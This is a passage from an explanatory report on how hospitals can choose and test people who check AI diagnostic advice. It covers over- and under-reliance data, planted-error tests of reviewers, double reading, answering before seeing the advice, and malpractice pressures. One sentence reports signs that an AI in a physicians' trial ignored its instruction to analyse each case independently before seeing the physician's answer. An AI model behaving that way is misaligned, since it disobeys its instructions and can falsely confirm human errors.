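The pilots' result differs from the usual finding in radiology, possibly because the two groups had different kinds of experience. A radiologist with 15 years of mammography has spent most of that time judging images, often without AI. A pilot with thousands of hours in a highly automated aircraft has spent much of that time watching systems that almost always work, which may teach pilots to trust the system as well as to fly the aircraft. If so, the experience radiologists gain while working with a reliable AI may protect them less than the experience they gained before they began using it.

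Professionals can also rely too little on good advice. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared members of the public with national security professionals who regularly made forecasts at work. The professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Because the advice was useful, the experiment does not show whether the professionals would have been better at rejecting a bad forecast.

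### Trained tutors and online novices

In an education experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues (*AI Knows Best?*, 2025) compared how 47 trained tutors and 48 novices from an online panel responded to right and wrong advice. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning sincere, specific and about the student's effort rather than ability. After studying guidelines and examples, they judged five sets of 20 pieces of praise, one without help and four with suggestions from GPT-4. The suggestions were right for 16 of every 20 pieces.

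Chen and colleagues report over-reliance of 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for novices, and under-reliance of 19.5% for tutors and 13.1% for novices. Those averages include the set that participants judged without AI, when they could not have relied on it, so separating the two conditions is more informative.

| | Tutors | Online novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
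| Errors where the AI was wrong, judging alone | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong, with its advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Errors where the AI was right, judging alone | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where the AI was right, with its advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 points and the novices' by 26. Correct advice lowered the tutors' error rate by 7 points and the novices' by about 12. Both kinds of advice influenced the tutors less, and because the AI was right four times in five, they gained less from it overall. Both groups scored below the 80% they would have got by copying every suggestion.

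Chen and colleagues describe the tutors as experts who under-relied on the AI. But the tutors were no more accurate than the novices when working alone, so greater skill at the task cannot explain their resistance. More likely, they saw judging praise as their job, much as the people who considered themselves good with money resisted financial advice without being much better at the decisions. The tutors were also young, 22 on average, and had been trained in tutoring, which is not quite the same as grading other people's praise.

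When the AI gave only its verdict, the tutors made errors on 66% of the items it got wrong and the novices on 76%. When it added a written reason, the error rates were 75% and 80%, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance. Written reasons made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, as they did for the members of the public who judged photographs of moles. They also increased the time participants spent on each item from about six seconds to about 11, with no significant improvement in accuracy.

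## Choosing who checks AI advice

A hospital that introduces an AI tool has to decide who should catch the tool's mistakes. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law has postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The hospital can assign checking by rank, choose people who have shown in a test that they catch wrong advice, or pair a junior with a senior. It can also require checkers to record their own judgement before seeing the advice. How much any of these rules achieves depends on how often the AI is wrong.

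### How much seniority is worth

The formula qa + (1 − q)r gives a rough estimate of a reader's final accuracy, where q is the share of AI suggestions that are right, and a and r are the reader's accuracy after right and wrong suggestions. In the mammography experiment, 30% of suggestions were wrong, so the estimate for an inexperienced reader is 0.70 × 79.7% + 0.30 × 19.8%, or about 62%. For a very experienced reader, it is 0.70 × 82.3% + 0.30 × 45.5%, or about 71%.

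| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Accuracy, inexperienced | Accuracy, very experienced | AI errors left uncorrected per 1,000 mammograms, inexperienced | AI errors left uncorrected per 1,000 mammograms, very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7% | 71.3% | 241 | 164 |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% | 40 | 27 |
| 1% | 79.1% | 81.9% | 8 | 5 |

Very experienced readers are almost ten percentage points more accurate than less experienced readers when the AI is wrong on 30% of mammograms, but fewer than four points more accurate when it is wrong on 5%. At the 5% rate, they would grade about 38 more of every 1,000 mammograms correctly, but only about 13 of those would be cases where the AI was wrong. The other 25 may be due to chance, because the two groups scored similarly on mammograms the AI got right.

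This calculation assumes that an inexperienced reader misreads four out of five of the mammograms the AI gets wrong, however accurate the AI is. If the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 mammograms, a very experienced reader corrects about 13 more of those errors than an inexperienced one. Nobody knows beforehand which 50 are wrong, so the very experienced reader has to read all 1,000, or about 78 for each extra error corrected. At two minutes a reading, that is more than two and a half hours of specialist time. Each extra correction takes about 13 readings if the AI is wrong on 30% of mammograms, and about 390 if it is wrong on 1%. A hospital might gladly spend the specialist time to avoid a missed cancer but not to avoid a slightly wrong grade.

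The calculation assumes that readers catch the same share of errors whether errors are common or rare, which is doubtful. People searching for something are more likely to overlook it when it seldom appears, a phenomenon called the target prevalence effect. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the related concern that, when AI sorts mammograms by risk, a radiologist reading a pile with an unusually high share of cancers may shift their threshold without noticing. Readers also have less reason to be suspicious of AI advice when errors are rare. If rarer errors lowered very experienced readers' accuracy on wrong advice halfway to that of inexperienced readers, the very experienced readers would correct 16 of the 50 errors instead of 23. The table is more useful for seeing how the benefit of seniority changes than for estimating its size in a particular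 clinic.

### Assigning by rank

The simplest rule is to set a minimum grade, so that only consultants, for example, may sign off a report that involved AI. The rule requires no testing, and patients and courts can easily understand it. The aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues is some of the best evidence for it, because the AI's false alarms strongly swayed the residents but had no effect on the most experienced readers.

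A reader's rank also affects how much weight their objection deserves. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants, 63% of those with senior residents and 67% of those with junior residents. The groups disagreed with the AI at different rates, so converting the counts to disagreements per 1,000 readings is more informative.

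| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI and were right | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| Disagreed with the AI and were wrong | 87 | 119 | 124 |

Consultants and senior residents spotted about the same number of the AI's mistakes, but consultants raised fewer mistaken objections. Replacing senior residents with consultants would therefore help a hospital find few additional AI errors on these results, though it would reduce the time spent on mistaken objections. These counts of disagreement do not show how many of their correct objections the readers would have kept under the influence of the AI's advice.

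The rule's main drawbacks are that it takes up the time of scarce specialists and that rank is a poor guide to skill. Years of experience predicted little in the larger studies. Professors of ear medicine rejected so much correct advice that senior residents overtook them, and experienced breast-screening readers missed many of the cancers that the AI had not flagged. A hospital that has to rely on credentials would probably do better to ask for training in the specific task. The residents who resisted wrong advice in the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had completed a rotation in breast imaging, although they were also further into their training.

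### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A hospital could instead test who catches wrong advice. It would mix deliberately wrong suggestions into cases with known answers, then assign the checking to the people who do best.

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. Threat image projection inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system then shows whether the threat was fictional. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in January 2020, forbade any warning that a fictional image was coming. It also required the system to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. Airports that used ready-made images of whole bags had to have enough of them that a screener would not normally see the same one twice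 in a year.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores reflect how well screeners find real threats. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation of difference in score, the odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half. The screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so the scores were better at ranking screeners than at predicting how many real threats they would catch.

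#### How many cases a stable score needs

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to luck. It rises with the length of the test according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = k × R / [1 + (k − 1) × R]

Here R is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new test is. At the airport, a reliability of 0.7 required an average of 125 projected images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for an individual, as it would if a hospital used it to bar someone from checking AI advice.

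A typical reader study can establish little about any one reader. By the same formula, a test with 12 errors, the number in the mammography experiment, would have a reliability of about 0.18 among the airport screeners, so more than four fifths of the differences between their scores would be due to luck. Medical readers may differ from one another more than trained screeners do, so fewer errors might be enough to rank them. But a reader who truly catches 45% of wrong suggestions could score from 17% to 73% on a test with 12 of them. With 100, the likely range is about 35% to 55%.

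The errors must also be hard enough to distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones. As the screeners' average score rose towards the maximum over the four years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score nears 90%. Similarly, an absurd AI suggestion that everyone rejects would not show which reviewers are better. The AI's own past mistakes would make better test material than invented ones, because they are the kind the reviewer will face.

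#### Measuring both errors

The airport data recorded only whether screeners found the threats. Buser and colleagues could not count false alarms, because many of the real bags that screeners stopped did break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. If a test of people who check AI advice counted only the errors they caught, someone who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how misleading this could be. The AI was wrong on 25% of trials. Participants overrode it on 39% of those trials and on 28% of the trials where it was right, so they were somewhat better than chance at choosing when to override. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so more than two thirds of all overrides were mistakes. If the same people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would wrongly override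 it about 14 times for every error they caught.

The experiment also compared ways of presenting the advice. Participants using one interface caught 43.8% of wrong suggestions and followed 67.8% of right ones, while those using another caught 35.4% and followed 77.4%. The two groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the first was less willing to take any advice. The definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use requires a person both to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and to act on the distinction, so a test of it needs to measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they follow right advice.

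A hospital has to weigh a candidate's accuracy when the AI is wrong against their accuracy when it is right. Suppose one candidate is right on 60% of cases with wrong advice and 80% with right advice, and another on 30% and 90%. If 5% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, the first candidate leaves 20 AI errors uncorrected per 1,000 cases and the second leaves 35, but the first also makes 95 more mistakes on cases where the AI was right. The first candidate is the better choice only if an uncorrected AI error does more than six times as much harm as a mistake on a case the AI got right. The test should also score false alarms and false reassurance separately, since experienced readers in breast screening resisted the AI's false alarms much better than its false reassurance.

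#### Cost and limits

Hospitals would have to test reviewers on past cases with known outcomes, because planting wrong advice in a real patient's case could endanger the patient. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues took a median of about two and a half minutes per X-ray when they saw the AI's findings from the start. At that speed, each reader would need about 84 hours for a test with a realistic 5% error rate, or 100 errors among 2,000 cases. Putting the 100 errors among only 200 cases would cut this to about eight hours, but the readers would soon learn to distrust the AI. Airports avoid choosing between a long test and an unrealistic error rate by spreading the test over months of ordinary work, which they can do because missing a projected picture of a bomb endangers nobody. The screeners saw an average of 345 projected images every six months, on about 3% of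 bags.

Screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep running covert tests. AI reviewers could make a similar mistake if they began to treat every odd suggestion as a test. A reviewer's score also goes out of date when the vendor updates the AI, because its errors may change. The airport study validated tests for finding weapons, but no comparable study shows that doctors chosen by their scores on planted errors catch more of an AI's mistakes in practice, and this is the largest gap in the evidence.

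### Pairing a junior with a senior

Many hospitals already have a senior check a junior's work. In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, for example, residents and radiologists with four to eight years of experience wrote the first reports, and radiologists with more than ten years read the scans again. With AI, the junior would usually see the advice first and the senior would review the result.

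The mammography figures suggest an upper limit on how many errors such a pair could correct. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a junior alone leaves 40 uncorrected and a senior alone leaves 27. If they judge independently and always settle their disagreements correctly, only the errors that mislead both will remain, which is 80.2% × 54.5% of the 50, or about 22. Adding a senior to a junior would then correct 18 more errors, but adding a junior to a senior would correct only five more. The real gains would be smaller, because both would have seen the same wrong suggestion. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, makes the general point that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them.

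The closest experiment is reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The second readers were not all senior to the first, so the experiment tested double reading in general. Across both kinds of first reading, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

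The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds that the final decision was correct were about twice as high if the first reader had been the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. Telling second readers that the first reading came from an AI raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

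That result suggests a weakness in pairing juniors with seniors. A junior who adopts the AI's wrong grade passes it to the senior as their own, and the senior may scrutinise it less than if it had come directly from the AI. Hospitals could reduce this risk by showing the senior both the AI's suggestion and what the junior thought before seeing it.

Asking for a second opinion only when it seems necessary would take less work than double reading. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three randomised experiments in which people received AI advice and sometimes a second opinion, from either a peer or another AI. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. When they could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. But people have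 to sense that something is wrong before they ask. The juniors in the intensive care simulation asked for help on most patients, which worked but would leave the senior little time for anything else.

Larger groups of reviewers are more dependable. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, reports that when five or six radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 50 of 60 instances, and when seven did, they were right in all 26. Few hospitals could afford seven readers per scan, but they could reserve a panel for cases where a first reader and the AI disagree and a mistake would be serious.

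### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

The same readers can be required to answer before they see the AI's advice, which is meant to give each of them an independent view to compare with it. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the strongest support. Physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. One group received AI advice after making their own diagnosis, a second received it alongside the patient's information, and a third had no AI. The first group was the most accurate and the third the least. The first group was also better than the second at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers attribute this to that group working through the patient's information more thoroughly and engaging more closely with the AI's reasoning. Thinking aloud may itself encourage careful reasoning, so the benefit could be smaller among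 doctors working silently.

Two other findings favour showing the advice first. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found better performance when clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

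The quality of the advice probably explains much of this conflict. The AI in the trial scored at least 87% alone, so following it more would tend to raise physicians' scores. Because the trial planted no errors, it could not show what happens when the advice is bad. The experiment with dog X-rays tested both correct and incorrect advice. On findings that specialists seldom disagree about, radiologists who answered first were two percentage points less accurate than the others when the AI's flags were right (94% against 96%) and four points more accurate when the flags were wrong. Answering first would raise average accuracy only if more than a third of the flags were wrong. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but the trade-off is likely to be similar elsewhere. Recording a judgement first makes most sense where adopting an AI error is much more harmful than making an ordinary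 mistake.

People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, as the veterinary radiologists were. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, found that 231 emergency doctors in Turkey were much more willing to reconsider. The doctors looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and then saw an AI's markings. In 339 responses they had ruled out a subtle collapse that was there, and in 211 of these, after seeing the AI's marking, they said they would order a CT scan. Ordering another test may be easier than withdrawing a diagnosis. Every marking was correct, so the study shows that answering first need not prevent doctors from using good advice, but it did not test how they respond to bad advice. Nearly a third of the doctors' paired answers were also logically inconsistent, so the exact figures are doubtful.

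The rule adds less time than one might expect. Veterinary radiologists who answered first averaged 191 seconds per dog X-ray, and the others averaged 189. In the physicians' trial, answering first took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance. The rule may also have drawbacks. The veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found the AI less useful.

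Grading before seeing the AI's answer can give readers little protection. In the Milan mammogram experiment, it reduced how often the least experienced readers followed a wrong grade by only about three points. A hospital can also undo the benefit by giving the reader's answer to the AI, which may then repeat the reader's mistake and falsely confirm it. In the physicians' trial, the AI received the physician's answers with the case and was told to analyse the case independently first, but Everett and colleagues found signs that it did not. The safest arrangement is for the AI to finish its analysis before it receives any human opinion.

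### Where future senior reviewers will come from

Assigning by rank and pairing both depend on having people who can read images without AI. Today's seniors mostly learned to do this before AI was available. In the mammography experiment, readers with about a year of breast imaging experience were barely better than novices at resisting wrong suggestions, and only those with about a decade did much better. If practice accounts for the difference, the skill takes years to develop. A hospital that stopped having trainees read cases without AI would save time immediately, but it might not notice their weaker skills until they became the seniors who check the AI.

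Some uses of AI directly remove the practice. The human first readers in the double-reading experiment included radiologists with one and two years of experience. If an AI takes over first readings, radiologists at that stage lose the chance to judge those cases themselves and learn from a colleague's second reading. The evidence that AI use erodes existing skills is mixed, but trainees may never acquire those skills.

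Having readers record a judgement before they see the AI's advice is probably the easiest way to limit skill loss, even where it does little for accuracy. Readers attempt each case unaided, then compare their answer with the AI's. Once biopsies or follow-up scans establish the diagnosis, hospitals can also use the first answers to track each reader's unaided accuracy. However, trainees may not try as hard if they know an AI will correct them, so hospitals would probably also need sessions with the AI switched off and a senior reviewing the work. Those sessions use specialist time that the AI was supposed to save. Researchers have looked hardest for skill loss in colonoscopy, but those studies did not measure how many unaided cases a trainee needs.

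### Malpractice and the pressure to agree

A reviewer who recognises a wrong suggestion must also be willing to reject it, and the law may discourage this. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research with mock juries. The main figures come from an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In that experiment, more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

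In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did. When the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% did. In the chest case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

These results give a radiologist a legal reason to accept the AI's conclusion whether it raises an alarm or finds nothing. Dismissing an alarm is risky because the alarm may prove right, and it will then count against the radiologist. Accepting a false reassurance is relatively safe because jurors were no harsher, and perhaps slightly more lenient, when the AI had made the same mistake. The most likely result is more follow-up scans for healthy people. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told Bettelheim that he was concerned about this kind of defensive medicine. However,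 the experiment did not measure what doctors do, and the participants read short accounts instead of sitting through a trial.

When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks that without that information, people tend to assume AI is nearly perfect. Hospitals could use their AI's measured error rates in court as well as in choosing reviewers.

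The order of reading matters to jurors too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly rejected the alarm. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the alarm, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. Recording a judgement first may therefore make it easier for a reviewer to stand by a disagreement with the AI, but a second look at every flagged scan takes time that a busy department may not have.

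In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also called for AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Such a shield could protect doctors who follow wrong advice without protecting those who wrongly reject good advice. Only protecting the second group would make it easier for doctors to override AI.

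Hospital management can also discourage staff from overriding the AI. Even the consultants in the Singapore study were wrong in slightly more than half of their disagreements with the AI. A department that treats every mistaken override as a failure will therefore penalise most objections from its best readers, who may then raise fewer correct objections too.
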